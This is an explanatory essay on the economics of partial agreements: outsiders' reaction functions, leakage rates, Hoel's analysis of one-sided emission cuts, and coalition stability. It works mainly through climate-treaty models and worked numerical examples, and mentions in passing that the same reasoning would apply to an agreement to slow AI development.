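# How outsiders respond to a partial agreement: reaction functions, leakage and restraint in AI development

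## How a partial agreement depends on what outsiders do

A partial agreement binds some of the parties that carry on a harmful activity and leaves the rest free. Countries have made such agreements about greenhouse gases, ozone-depleting chemicals and fish stocks, and an agreement to slow AI development would also be partial if only some developers joined. Its effect would depend on how far members cut back and on how outsiders responded. Outsiders may do more of the activity, carry on as before, or cut back too. Economists have studied these responses since about 1990, mostly in the case of climate treaties. An early example is Michael Hoel's 1991 analysis of a country that cuts its emissions alone.

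The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was a partial agreement. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, counts roughly 200 countries that emit greenhouse gases, of which 38 industrialized ones accepted ceilings. Their target was to cut emissions to 5.2% below the 1990 level in 2008 to 2012. China and India had no ceiling and could respond however they chose. This worried the United States, partly because it feared that cutting emissions at home would raise them abroad. In 1997 the Senate resolved unanimously that "meaningful" participation by developing countries was a condition of ratifying, as Finus (2008) notes in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, and in 2001 the country withdrew.

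*Members* are the parties an agreement binds, and *outsiders* are the rest (signatories and non-signatories in the literature). *Output* is the activity the agreement limits, such as emissions in a climate treaty or the pace of capability research in an AI agreement. A party's *reaction function*, or best response, is the rule that gives its best level of output for each level the others might choose.

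The slope of that function matters most. If it slopes down, outsiders raise output when members cut theirs, and economists call the outputs *strategic substitutes*. If it slopes up, outsiders cut output too, and the outputs are *strategic complements*. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a paper about competing firms by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983; journal version 1985), introduced the terms. Firms' choices are substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm, such as a lower price or a larger quantity, lowers what its rivals earn from being slightly more aggressive themselves, and complements if it raises what they earn from doing so. The test concerns this additional profit, not total profit, so a rival can lose money overall and still gain more than before from playing more aggressively.

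The *leakage rate* measures the response as the rise in outsiders' output divided by the members' cut. If members cut 100 units and outsiders add 20, the rate is 20% and total output falls by 80. The rate is negative when outsiders cut as well.

Measuring leakage requires separating outsiders' response to an agreement from other reasons their output might rise. Norway, the Faroe Islands and the UK settled mackerel quotas among themselves in June 2024, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). Russia, which was not a party, set its own quota for 2026 at 67,548 tonnes, nearly five times its 2004 quota, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Russia may have been taking fish that others left in the sea, but the stock also changes a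 great deal. Scientists' advice on the total catch went from just over 174,000 tonnes to just under 352,000 in a single year, Jonassen (2026) reported in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, so a quota can grow with no change in how one country responds to another. Calling any of Russia's increase leakage would require knowing what quota it would have set if the others had shown no restraint.

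### The standard slope

We can use a model to answer that kind of question because it covers outcomes both with and without the agreement. In the usual version, a party that produces output e gains a·e − (b/2)e² from it and loses (d/2)E² from the total output E of all parties. Here a is the value of the first unit of output, b sets how quickly further units lose value, and d sets how quickly the harm from one more unit grows as the total rises. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) work through an example of this form with b set to 1 in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*.

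An outsider expands until the benefit of one more unit, a − b·e, equals the harm that unit does to the outsider itself, d·E. It ignores the harm to everyone else. Its best output therefore satisfies

b·e = a − d·E.

When members cut, E falls and one more unit does less harm, so the outsider finds it worthwhile to produce more. For a single outsider that takes everyone else's amount as given, the slope of the reaction function is −d/(b + d). This is the quadratic case of a general formula in Finus (2000), *Game Theory and International Environmental Co-operation*. The slope lies between 0 and −1, so a lone outsider offsets part of a cut but never all of it.

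With several outsiders, each one reacts to the other outsiders as well as to the members. Let X be the members' combined output and Y the combined output of m outsiders. Adding up the m conditions gives

b·Y = m·a − m·d·(X + Y),

and solving for Y gives

Y = (m·a − m·d·X) / (b + m·d).

When X falls by one unit, Y rises by md/(b + md), which is the leakage rate. If b = 1 and d = 0.05, five outsiders offset 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the members' cut, and ten offset 0.5/1.5, or 33%. Multiplying a lone outsider's response (just under 5%) by ten would give 48%, which is too high because each outsider that expands makes expansion slightly less attractive to the other nine.

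With a = 10 and ten parties, each party produces 6.67 units when there is no agreement, for a total of 66.7. If five of them cut their combined output by 10 units, the other five each add 0.4, or 2 in all, so the total falls by 8.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by d gives m/(m + b/d), which depends only on the number of outsiders and the ratio of b to d. Finus reached the same two conclusions in words in the 2004 overview: leakage grows with the number of countries outside and when abatement brings them large benefits relative to its costs. Leakage should therefore be a bigger problem for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which have cheap substitutes, than for greenhouse gases. The same reasoning makes the effort to bring developing countries into the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, look shrewd in hindsight.

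Outsiders respond even more strongly if they can clean up without producing less. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2022), in *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately*, let each country choose its emissions and its clean-up effort independently. When members cut emissions, an outsider can then both emit more and clean up less. If the cost of one more unit of clean-up rises as steeply as the value of one more unit of emissions falls, leakage from the five outsiders in the example above rises from 20% to 33% under their formula. Without the clean-up option, the formula reduces to md/(b + md).

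All of this depends on d, which measures the *curvature* of the damage, not its size. Suppose that each unit of total output does the same harm h however much there already is, so that the loss is h·E. The outsider's condition becomes b·e = a − h. Others' output no longer appears in it, so the outsider doesn't change its own output when they change theirs, even if h is enormous. A country can suffer badly from climate change and still have a flat reaction function. Outsiders that suffer no damage, which Grabisch and colleagues call invulnerable, do not respond either and should not be counted in m. If five of ten outsiders are invulnerable, the group offsets 20%, not 33%.

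Outsiders' reaction functions can even slope upward. *The global emission game* (Heugues, 2013) showed that this happens when damage is concave, meaning that each further unit of emissions does less harm than the one before. It also observed that almost all of the literature on climate cooperation had assumed a downward slope. The standard leakage result therefore depends partly on a convenient assumption about the shape of damage.

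### Joining, then choosing output

So far the membership has been fixed. Coalition models add a first stage in which the parties decide whether to join. In the basic version that Finus set out in 2008, all countries decide at the same time, there is only one agreement, and any country may join it. In the second stage, the countries choose their output. Members maximize their combined payoff, so each takes into account the harm it does to other members, while each outsider maximizes only its own payoff. The model assumes that members keep their promises.

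Countries anticipate the results of the output stage when deciding whether to join. A coalition is *stable* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. This test comes from 1983 work on price cartels, which have the same problem because a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without restricting its own sales.

The ten-party example shows how the test can fail. Suppose three parties form a coalition, and each ends up 4.8 units of payoff better off than with no agreement. If one of them leaves and the other two adjust, the one that left is 14.1 units better off than with no agreement, so it leaves. Coalitions that pass the test in models of this kind tend to be very small. They have two to four members in the version solved in *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2006). *Environmental Coalitions with Heterogeneous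 Countries* (Botteon and Carraro, 1998) found that leakage shrinks the coalition further.

Models also differ in the order of moves. In the *simultaneous* version (Nash-Cournot in the literature), members and outsiders choose output at the same time, so outsiders can't observe a cut and then react to it. Their "response" is a comparison between two equilibria, one with the coalition and one without. In the *leader* version (Stackelberg), the members choose first, knowing how outsiders will react, and the outsiders choose after seeing the members' output. The outsiders' reaction function is the same in both versions, but the size of the members' cut differs.

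The two versions give the following results for three members and seven outsiders, with a, b and d as before. Gains are relative to no agreement.

| | Output per member | Output per outsider | Total output | Gain per member | Gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 6.67 | 6.67 | 66.7 | – | – |
| Simultaneous | 1.67 | 7.22 | 55.6 | 4.8 | 35.6 |
| Leader | 3.40 | 7.03 | 59.4 | 6.7 | 24.0 |

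The leakage rate is 26% in both versions. Members who foresee it cut less, because outsiders will replace about a quarter of each unit they give up. This makes members better off, but total output ends up higher. According to Diamantoudi and colleagues, counting the harm to fellow members leads a coalition to cut, while the *leadership effect* leads it to cut less and leave more of the burden to outsiders.

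However, once the seven outsiders have settled on 7.03 each, the three members would prefer to cut their own output from 3.4 to about 1.8 each. If outsiders expect this cut, the members lose the advantage of moving first. The leader version therefore fits a real agreement only if its members can fix their output in advance and make others believe it. A treaty with published ceilings and a long term looks more like the leader version than an informal promise does.

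### Three things called leakage

The formula md/(b + md) describes a *policy response*, in which a government sees that others' cuts have reduced the harm from its own next unit of output and relaxes its policy. Writers on climate policy also use "leakage" for two processes that don't require such a decision.

A *market effect* works through prices. If members save energy, they buy less oil, so its price drops and people elsewhere burn more of it. In the 2004 overview, Finus treats this as an effect that can add to the policy response. It is larger when prices are more sensitive, and it can occur even if the outsider country's government hasn't noticed the agreement.

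The other is *relocation*. A company that faces costly rules in one country moves its production to a country with looser ones, and the emissions go with it. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2026), uses the term in this sense in a factsheet on climate alliances. An earlier paper from the agency, Umweltbundesamt (2018), in effect divides relocation by speed and permanence. Existing plants abroad can take over production and market share, or companies can shift their investment so that the capacity itself ends up elsewhere.

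In the quadratic model, leakage from outsiders' policy response can approach 100% as the number of outsiders grows, but cannot exceed it. Relocation can push leakage above 100%, because a factory that moves to a place with dirtier power or older equipment can emit more than it did at home. A cut by members may then raise the world total. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' panel on climate science, discussed estimates above 100% and explained why they are unlikely in practice. Such estimates arise when most of the emissions savings come from driving industry abroad, but the energy-intensive industries that could move accounted for only 15–20% of industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions, while power stations and household heating mostly stay where they are.

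The remedies also differ by type of leakage. A border tax on imported steel weakens the motive to move a steel plant but does little about the price of oil. Wider membership should help against all three types, since it leaves fewer places for production to move. A systematic review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found that estimated leakage rates are typically lower when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions.

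The three can also have different effects within one country. An outsider that suffers no climate damage has a flat reaction function, so its government changes nothing when members cut, yet its drivers still buy more fuel when the price falls. Another outsider might tighten its own rules because the members did, but its emissions might still rise as foreign factories arrive. Someone looking only at that country's total emissions would conclude that its government had taken advantage of the agreement.

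## Hoel's analysis of a one-sided cut

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied only the policy response, leaving out market effects and relocation. Environmental groups often press their own government to cut emissions further than its own interest requires, without waiting for other countries. Hoel asked what would happen if a government agreed. The argument first appeared in a University of Oslo memorandum, Hoel (1989), *Global Environmental Problems*.

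### Cutting without a treaty

Two countries emit the same pollutant, and the total harms both. Clean-up (abatement in the literature) is easier to work with here than emissions. It is the amount by which emissions fall below what they would be if nobody cared about the environment. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two countries' clean-up and X the sum. Country i gets a benefit Bᵢ(X) from the total and pays a cost Cᵢ(xᵢ) for its own part. Each further unit brings less benefit and costs more than the one before. As before, a self-interested country stops where one more unit would cost it as much as it gains, so that Bᵢ′(X) = Cᵢ′(xᵢ), where the prime marks the benefit or cost of one more unit.

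Hoel then has country 1 behave as if every unit of total clean-up were worth an extra amount h to it. (This h is unrelated to the harm per unit in the previous section.) Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, restate the model in order to test it in a laboratory. In their notation, the two countries now stop where

B₁′(X) + h = C₁′(x₁) and B₂′(X) = C₂′(x₂).

The extra value might come from altruism or from voters who like a cleaner world. The analysis is the same either way, but it depends on h being fixed, which means the government can't adjust it tactically.

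The total X must rise. If it did not, one more unit of clean-up would be worth at least as much to country 2 as before, so country 2 would do at least as much. Country 1 would do more because of h, so the total would rise after all. Because X rises, one more unit is worth less to country 2, which therefore cleans up less and emits more, as its downward-sloping reaction function implies. Country 2's reduction in clean-up is smaller than country 1's increase, since the total still rises.

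Sturm and Weimann give a numerical example with five countries, four of them identical. When h is zero, country 1 cleans up 30 units and the others clean up 47 each, for a total of 218. When h is about 64, country 1 cleans up 40 units and the others 46 each, for a total of 224. Country 1's ten extra units raise the total by six, a leakage rate of 40%.

Country 1 loses from this and the others gain. If we leave out the extra value h, Country 1's payoff drops from 11,707 to about 10,676 in the experiment's currency, while each of the other four countries' payoffs rises from 38,611 to 40,564. The five countries' combined payoff rises by roughly 6,800.

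Such a joint gain is certain if an extra unit of clean-up is worth no more to country 1 than to any other country. Otherwise a gain is still possible, but Hoel's result doesn't guarantee it. The country that values clean-up least stops when its next unit would still cost less than any other country's, so shifting some of the work there saves money. The country most likely to volunteer is presumably the one that cares most about pollution. The guarantee doesn't cover that country, which has already done the cheaper parts of its clean-up.

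Andersson (1990), an early reader of the memorandum, wrote in *Government Failure* that a one-sided cut may raise total emissions because other countries respond by emitting more. Under Hoel's assumptions, the total can rise only if countries negotiate, because without a treaty the others offset only part of the cut.

### When talks follow

Suppose the countries expect to negotiate, and country 1 commits beforehand to a cut it will make even if the talks fail. *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000) reports that Hoel predicts the treaty with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get if the talks failed. Country 1's commitment changes that fallback for both sides. Country 2 would now enjoy a cleaner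 world without a treaty and without making any extra cut itself, so it needs the treaty less and can hold out for an easier target.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this can end in more pollution. Two countries each value a unit of total clean-up at 8. Cleaning up x units costs the high-cost country 4x² and the low-cost country x²/2. Without an agreement, the high-cost country cleans up 1 unit and the low-cost country cleans up 8. Each unit is worth 8 to them however much is cleaned up in total, so neither country reacts to the other outside the talks. Any change in the result therefore comes only from the bargaining.

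With no promises beforehand, the countries agree to clean up 3 and 12 units. The low-cost country's payoff rises from 40 without a treaty to 48 with one. If the high-cost country first promises to clean up 2 units whatever happens, the low-cost country gets 48 even if the talks fail. That equals its payoff under the treaty, so it no longer has a reason to sign that treaty. The table shows the new bargain and the outcome if the low-cost country makes the promise instead.

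| Promise before the talks | High-cost country's clean-up under the treaty | Low-cost country's clean-up under the treaty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 12.00 | 15.00 |
| High-cost country promises 2 | 3.31 | 11.46 | 14.77 |
| Low-cost country promises 10 | 2.73 | 12.62 | 15.35 |

When the high-cost country makes the promise, it cleans up 0.31 units more under the treaty and the low-cost country cleans up 0.54 units less, so total cleanup falls. The promise also lowers the high-cost country's own payoff under the treaty from 84 to about 74. When the low-cost country makes the promise, total cleanup rises. With payoffs of this shape, a small promise lowers the final total if it comes from the country that would clean up less on its own, and raises it if it comes from the one that would clean up more.

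The changes in the total are small, but they include both increases and decreases. Van der Heijden and Moxnes report that, in general, total emissions in Hoel's bargaining case can rise or fall depending on the parameters, and that the effects become negligible when the country acting alone is small. Sturm and Weimann mention this case only briefly and overstate it, implying that an early cut always leads to less clean-up after the talks.

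If the two countries in the example could pay each other, they would settle on 2 and 16 units, which gives the largest joint payoff. An earlier promise by either country would affect only the size of the payment. Andersson saw no great obstacle to such payments, since one country can generally check what equipment another has installed and pay accordingly. Hoel's problem remains where governments won't pay each other to clean up.

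Hoel concluded that "it might not be particularly sensible" for an environmental group to try to force its government into a one-sided cut (quoted in Brandt, *Unilateral actions*, 2003). Endres and Finus, in *Playing a better global warming game*, added that good intentions can lower a treaty's clean-up targets and make the treaty less stable.

Zagonari (1998), in *International Pollution Problems*, changed both the preferences and the setting. Each country cares about consumption as well as the environment, and its technology fixes how much pollution comes with each unit it produces. With these welfare functions, total emissions in a one-off game are always higher without cooperation than with it. Zagonari then let the game run over time, with each government adjusting its emissions to the current state of the environment. In one version, where one of the two countries is indifferent to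 the environment, pollution ends up lower without cooperation only if the other country cares a great deal about future generations and has relatively little bargaining power.

The second condition makes sense, because a weak negotiator would probably get a treaty that mostly reflects the other side's indifference. Zagonari's result, however, compares acting alone with cooperating, whereas Hoel asked how an early cut affects later talks. A country that met both of Zagonari's conditions might do better to skip the talks, but if it still meant to negotiate, Hoel's warning would apply.

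### What a good example would have to do

People who call for one-sided cuts usually expect others to follow. Sturm and Weimann quote Germany's environment minister, who announced in 2002 that "Germany remains the leader in international climate protection" and that it had to keep that position. Hoel deliberately left this argument out, stating that the paper does not consider whether one country's action "might lead to similar behavior from other countries". Hoel assumes that every country except the first acts purely in its own interest, which rules out following an example.

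The paper calculates what a country loses if its example persuades nobody, so it doesn't refute the good-example argument. In the five-country case, the country loses four of the ten extra units and about 1,000 in payoff, and it may lose more in later talks.

In the model, going first to make the cut more visible doesn't help either, because of the leadership effect. If country 1 has no extra concern for the environment, it cleans up 18.4 units when it moves first, compared with 30 when all countries choose at once, and total cleanup falls from 218 to 211. Even with the extra value h, it cleans up only 24.6 units when it moves first, which is still less than the 30 it would clean up without that concern if all countries chose at once.

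Van der Heijden and Moxnes calculate how strongly followers must respond for a leader to recover the loss from cutting its own pollution, using a simple game with one leader and four followers. Each player divides tokens between a polluting project and a clean one. A token in the polluting project earns its owner 0.3 more but reduces every player's payoff by 0.1, including the owner's. A leader who moves one token to the clean project therefore loses 0.2, and gets back 0.1 for each token that a follower moves in response. The leader breaks even if each of the four followers matches half of its cut, but purely selfish followers would match none of it.

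Real governments might follow anyway. Van der Heijden and Moxnes suggest they may do so out of fairness or a wish to look good. They add that governments often don't know what clean-up would cost them, since estimates differ widely, and may learn by copying a country that seems to have managed it. This last reason requires no goodwill, as long as governments learn something new from the early cut.

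### A cut as evidence

Brandt objects that Hoel never explains h. A rational government that understood the model would not cut alone, so the model can't explain why some governments do. Brandt keeps the countries self-interested but changes what they know.

If a country can keep its clean-up costs secret and nothing else changes, it cleans up less than it otherwise would. It does this to make its costs look high, because others would then expect it to do little and would do more themselves. Brandt remarks that this looks more like free riding than like setting an example.

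The result reverses when costs are linked across countries. If one country finds that wind turbines are cheap to connect to its power grid, they will probably be cheap for other windy countries too. In Brandt's second model, one country pays to find out what clean-up costs, which are the same for everyone. If costs are low, it wants the others to know, so that they clean up more. But it would want them to believe this even if costs were high, so they won't trust a report from its own consultants. Instead, it cleans up so much that a country with high costs would lose by doing the same, even if that fully convinced the others that costs were low. The others see this, conclude that their own costs are low, and clean up more.

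Reaction functions still slope down in this model, but the early cut shifts them, so the other countries want to clean up more than before at any given level of clean-up by country 1. Hoel's no-treaty result still holds for cuts that give other countries no new information.

Brandt's result needs several things to hold at once:

- The costs must be closely linked. Below a certain correlation, the early cut no longer pays.
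- The country must have no cheaper way to prove what it has learned. If others could inspect its accounts and trust them, it would not need to cut so far.
- The other countries must have been holding back because they thought clean-up was expensive. If they already knew that it was cheap and were leaving the work to others, the cut would give them no reason to change.

Even then the first mover may be disappointed. Countries differ in how strongly they expect others to respond, and the one that expects the strongest response goes first. Its estimate is likely to be too high, for the same reason that auction winners often overpay. Brandt suggests that countries with strong environmental commitments are especially prone to this error because they tend to believe that others share their values.

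In the same paper, Brandt argued that a one-sided cut can reveal costs but not damage, since one country's emissions are too small a part of the total to show how harmful the total is. Ten years later, Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, built a model in which an early cut does signal high damage. The two positions are compatible if we separate the physical harm from how much a government minds it, because other countries can learn from a cut how worried the government making it is, even if they learn nothing new about the climate.

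The 2013 model has two periods. Countries choose their emissions in the first, and a treaty sets them in the second. Each country knows whether its own damage is high or low, but the others have to guess. The more convinced they are that a country suffers high damage, the stricter the treaty's targets are for everyone, including that country. A country that looks badly affected therefore gets a stricter target itself but benefits from stricter targets abroad. If that benefit outweighs the stricter target at home, a country with high damage cuts early, by just enough that a country with low damage would not gain by copying it. The others then accept larger cuts, and total emissions fall. Brandt and Nannerup suggest that the European Union's offer of a 30% cut may have been a signal of this kind.

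Brandt and Nannerup contrast this finding with Hoel's result, but it holds in only one of the two cases in their model. In the other, the stricter target at home outweighs the stricter targets abroad, so a country gains by emitting more before the talks to seem less concerned about the damage. They mention this case and set it aside. Which case applies depends on how the particular treaty shares out the cuts, so the general model does not settle it. They also cite earlier work in which countries hold back investment in clean technology to improve their position in later talks, which fits Hoel's account of bargaining better than their own.

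Private information doesn't always favour the country that moves early. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, also assumed that countries are unsure of one another's clean-up costs, but studied a country that commits to a high level of clean-up before it negotiates. The commitment leaves less for a treaty to achieve, which makes an efficient treaty less likely. Likewise, in the two-country example, the high-cost country's promise shrinks the two sides' combined gain from a treaty from 24 to about 15. Brandt and Nannerup's early cut avoids this because it lasts only until the treaty takes effect. It shows how much the country minds the damage without guaranteeing the others extra clean-up if the talks fail.

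## Agreements when outsiders raise output as members cut

Hoel considered one country cutting its emissions alone. A treaty binds several countries, and any of them can later withdraw, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States from the Paris Agreement. If outsiders raise their output when members cut, they offset part of the members' cuts and make membership less attractive compared with leaving.

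The ten-party example illustrates the size of both effects. Without an agreement, each party produces 6.67 units, for a total of 66.7. The gains and losses below are relative to that outcome. For now, all parties choose output at the same time.

Suppose two of the ten agree to cut. Each counts the harm to its partner as well as to itself, and so lowers its output to 3.75. If the other eight kept their output unchanged, the two would gain 4.6 each. But the eight each add about 0.2 units, which replaces 29% of the cut, and the two end up 0.5 worse off than with no agreement.

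Small coalitions are especially vulnerable when outsiders respond this way, because only a few members cut output while many outsiders raise theirs. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021), in *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, simulated coalitions among 100 identical countries. In one case, a new member makes the existing members better off only if it is at least the seventh to join, and the existing members and the newcomer gain as a group only if it is at least the sixteenth.

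### One member's decision to leave

A coalition of three does better than a pair, with each member gaining 4.8, but a member gains even more by leaving. The table breaks down the change in the leaving member's payoff if the other two continue the agreement.

| | Output before | Output after | Effect on the leaver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaver | 1.67 | 6.88 | +29.8 from producing more, −15.1 from the harm this does to itself |
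| Each of the two remaining members | 1.67 | 3.75 | −13.1 for the two together |
| Each of the seven outsiders | 7.22 | 6.88 | +7.7 for the seven together |
| All ten | 55.6 | 62.5 | +9.3 |

A country that leaves gains a lot by giving up its own restraint, even after the extra harm to itself. The remaining members then restrain themselves less, because each now counts the harm to two countries instead of three. This is the only penalty for leaving in the model. The higher total makes outsiders' next unit of output more harmful, so they cut back, which offsets more than half of the penalty. Without that offset, the country would gain only 1.6 by leaving.

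A party that leaves a large coalition may face no penalty. Suppose all ten parties are members, each producing 1.67 units and gaining 75, and one leaves and raises its output to 9.02. The other nine lower theirs from 1.67 to 1.18. They have a reason to produce more, since they have one fewer member to protect, but this is outweighed by the leaver's pollution, which has made every further unit more harmful. Together they offset 60% of the leaver's increase, and its gain rises from 75 to almost 107. Since there were no outsiders to begin with, this result comes from the members' own downward-sloping reaction function. Finus and colleagues allow for the same effect in their general model, where each member of a large coalition may do less as the coalition grows.

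These calculations assume that the others stay in when one country leaves, which may be too favourable to the leaver. Grabisch and colleagues contrast this with an assumption from cooperative game theory, that any departure destroys the agreement. If leaving the coalition of three made it collapse, the leaver would lose its gain of 4.8, so it would stay. The same threat would hold a coalition of all ten together. Between these extremes, a farsighted country would work out which others would leave after it did. Grabisch and colleagues also find that a direct cost of leaving can support a larger coalition.

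A country thinking of leaving the full agreement has reason to doubt the threat of collapse, though, because once it had left, the remaining nine would still gain far more by continuing than by abandoning the agreement.

### Free riding without leakage

Countries would want to leave the agreement even if outsiders never responded, since they could still benefit from the others' restraint without restraining themselves. We can separate this free riding from leakage by changing the example in two steps.

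In the first variation, each unit of total output does a constant 3.33 of harm to every party. This leaves the outcome without an agreement unchanged but makes every party's reaction function flat. In the second, harm rises with total output again, but outsiders, including any country that leaves, keep their output fixed at 6.67. The last column of the table shows the original example. Each cell gives a member's gain if it stays, followed by its gain if it leaves.

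| Coalition size | Constant harm | Rising harm, outsiders fixed | Rising harm, outsiders respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 / 0 | 4.6 / 0 | −0.5 / 0 |
| 3 | 22.2 / 22.2 | 15.3 / 17.7 | 4.8 / 14.1 |
| 4 | 44.4 / 66.7 | 27.8 / 41.2 | 14.6 / 35.6 |
| Stable size | 3 | 2 | none |

Free riding alone shrinks the agreement from ten members to three, assuming a country stays in when it is indifferent. If each added unit of output does more harm than the last, the agreement shrinks to two, because each cut the members make makes the next cut less worthwhile. Leakage then breaks up the remaining pair.

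Leakage reduces payoffs more than it reduces the number of members. In a coalition of three, it lowers the gain from staying by 10.5 and the gain from leaving by 3.6, so the net reward for leaving rises from 2.4 to 9.3.

The figure of three doesn't depend on how severe the harm is. With constant harm h per unit, each of s members cuts its output by (s − 1)h. After subtracting the cost of the cut, a member gains (s − 1)²h²/2, while an outsider gains s(s − 1)h² at no cost. A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a coalition of s − 1, so it stays only if

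(s − 1)²/2 ≥ (s − 1)(s − 2).

This holds only for s up to 3. The h² cancels because it appears on both sides. More severe harm makes members cut more, but it also makes others' cuts more valuable to a free rider in the same proportion.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that a self-enforcing agreement has three members in this case. The number falls to two if the cost of each further unit of clean-up rises at an increasing rate, as in a cost curve Barrett took from estimates for greenhouse gases.

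Three members can't achieve much among many countries. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2013, give the share of the possible worldwide gain that a coalition of three captures among N countries as

12(N − 2) / (N(N − 1)²).

The share is about 12% with ten countries and 0.12% with a hundred. The formula applies when outsiders do not respond and harm is low enough that even a full agreement would not cut emissions to zero. Therefore, even if leakage were eliminated and nothing else changed, most countries would still prefer to stay out of a climate treaty.

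Karp and Simon also consider the case where each further unit of clean-up brings less benefit, so that outsiders do less whenever a new member joins. They show that a large agreement can still survive if the cost of a further unit is low up to a point and then rises sharply. Outsiders clean up almost to that point whether or not another country joins, so they barely respond to a new member. This shows that outsiders' responses depend on the technology they have. But the same cost curve also means that joining adds little to a country's costs, since an outsider already does almost as much as a member of a slightly smaller coalition. The result therefore doesn't show that stopping leakage is enough to hold an agreement together.

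Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco also had countries choose simultaneously in a 1993 paper, and found similarly small coalitions. Grabisch and colleagues credit that paper and Barrett's with the standard finding that typically only two or three countries join. Which number a model gives depends largely on how harm grows with emissions. Three countries join when each extra unit of emissions does the same harm and the marginal cost of clean-up rises in a straight line. When each extra unit does more harm as total emissions rise, Finus and colleagues prove for their quadratic model that the stable coalition has at most two members, and it may have only one, which means no agreement.

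### When members move first

Agreements can sustain more members if the coalition commits to its output before outsiders choose theirs. When deciding how much to cut, members then allow for the leakage they expect.

In the ten-party example, outsiders replace 26% of any cut made by a coalition of three. When members choose at the same time as outsiders, each counts the harm from a unit of output three times, once for each member. When members move first, they count it only about 2.2 times (3 × 0.74), because each unit they give up lowers total output by only 0.74 units. Members who move first therefore produce 3.40 units each, compared with 1.67 when everyone chooses at the same time.

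The smaller cut reduces the gain from being outside. With simultaneous choice, a country that leaves the coalition of three gains 14.1 from the restraint of the other two. If those two move first, they restrain themselves less and the leaver gains only 6.4. It would gain 6.7 by staying, so it stays. A fourth country would gain 16.3 by joining but 24.0 by remaining outside, so it doesn't join. An agreement of three is therefore stable, whereas the same ten parties could not sustain even an agreement of two when everyone chose at once.

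Barrett found by simulation that letting a coalition move first could enlarge it, and Finus and colleagues later proved this for a general model of identical countries. When outputs are strategic substitutes, moving first makes a coalition of any given size better off and outsiders worse off. The stable coalition is therefore at least as large as it would be if all countries chose simultaneously. Their results go in the opposite direction when outputs are strategic complements. The proof covers both countries that can adapt to climate change and countries that can only cut emissions, although some steps assume that reaction functions are straight lines.

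The theorem doesn't establish which version leads to lower total emissions. In this example, a coalition of three cuts less when it moves first, but it would break up if it chose at the same time as outsiders, and total emissions would be 66.7 instead of 59.4. With other numbers, the smaller cuts could outweigh the benefit of having more members.

Members that move first can even do less than they would have done without an agreement. According to Diamantoudi and colleagues, this happens below a critical coalition size, where the leadership effect is stronger than members' concern for one another. If countries can only choose their emissions, and the value and harm of emissions are quadratic as in the example, their formula for n countries reduces to

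(b + nd)/(b + d).

At the critical coalition size, members multiply the harm by the number of members and then discount it for leakage, and the two adjustments cancel, so members behave exactly like outsiders. The critical size is about 1.4 in the example, so every coalition of two or more shows some restraint.

It rises to 5.5 if harm increases twenty times as fast (d = 1). Outsiders then respond very strongly, and a coalition of five would exploit this by producing 1.80 units per member, about twice what each would produce without an agreement. The five outsiders would cut their output to 0.16 each to limit the harm, but total output would still rise from 9.1 to 9.8. Each outsider would be 14.1 worse off than with no agreement, so one of them would rather join and gain 0.7.

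With six members, the pattern reverses. Members produce 0.16 units each and outsiders 1.80, and the total falls to 8.2. A seventh country would get 4.5 by joining and 15.5 by staying out, so the coalition stops growing at six. Most of the countries have joined, mainly to avoid being outsiders facing a smaller coalition.

| | Slowly rising harm (d = 0.05) | Steeply rising harm (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
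| Total output if nobody cared about the harm | 100 | 100 |
| Total without an agreement | 66.7 | 9.1 |
| Stable coalition when members move first | 3 | 6 |
| Total with that coalition | 59.4 | 8.2 |
| Total if all ten cooperated | 16.7 | 1.0 |

The coalition of six removes less than one unit from the total, while the coalition of three removes more than seven. When harm rises steeply, each party has a strong reason of its own to hold back, so the ten parties remove 91 of the 100 units without any agreement, which leaves little for a treaty to remove.

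A stable coalition is either small or has little to gain. Economists call this the *paradox of cooperation*, a phrase that Finus and colleagues trace to Barrett. Barrett also studied the problem as a game that countries repeat indefinitely and again concluded that agreements can do little to improve the outcome.

In simulations by Finus and colleagues that vary the cost of clean-up, more countries join when there is less to gain from cooperating. When clean-up is expensive, outsiders barely respond to one another's choices. Full cooperation among the 100 countries would raise their combined welfare by 136%, but only three countries join when members move first, and welfare rises by 1.9%. When clean-up costs a hundredth as much, 15 countries join, but full cooperation would add only 0.27% to welfare, and the coalition's gain rounds to zero. When clean-up is cheaper still, all 100 countries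 join, but the agreement changes almost nothing.

Those figures are percentages of the welfare countries would have without an agreement, so they depend on what the model counts as welfare. A useful second measure is the share of the available gain that a coalition captures. In the ten-party example, the coalition of three captures about 25%, while the coalition of six, with twice the members, captures about 20%. Neither share is negligible, partly because there are only ten parties.

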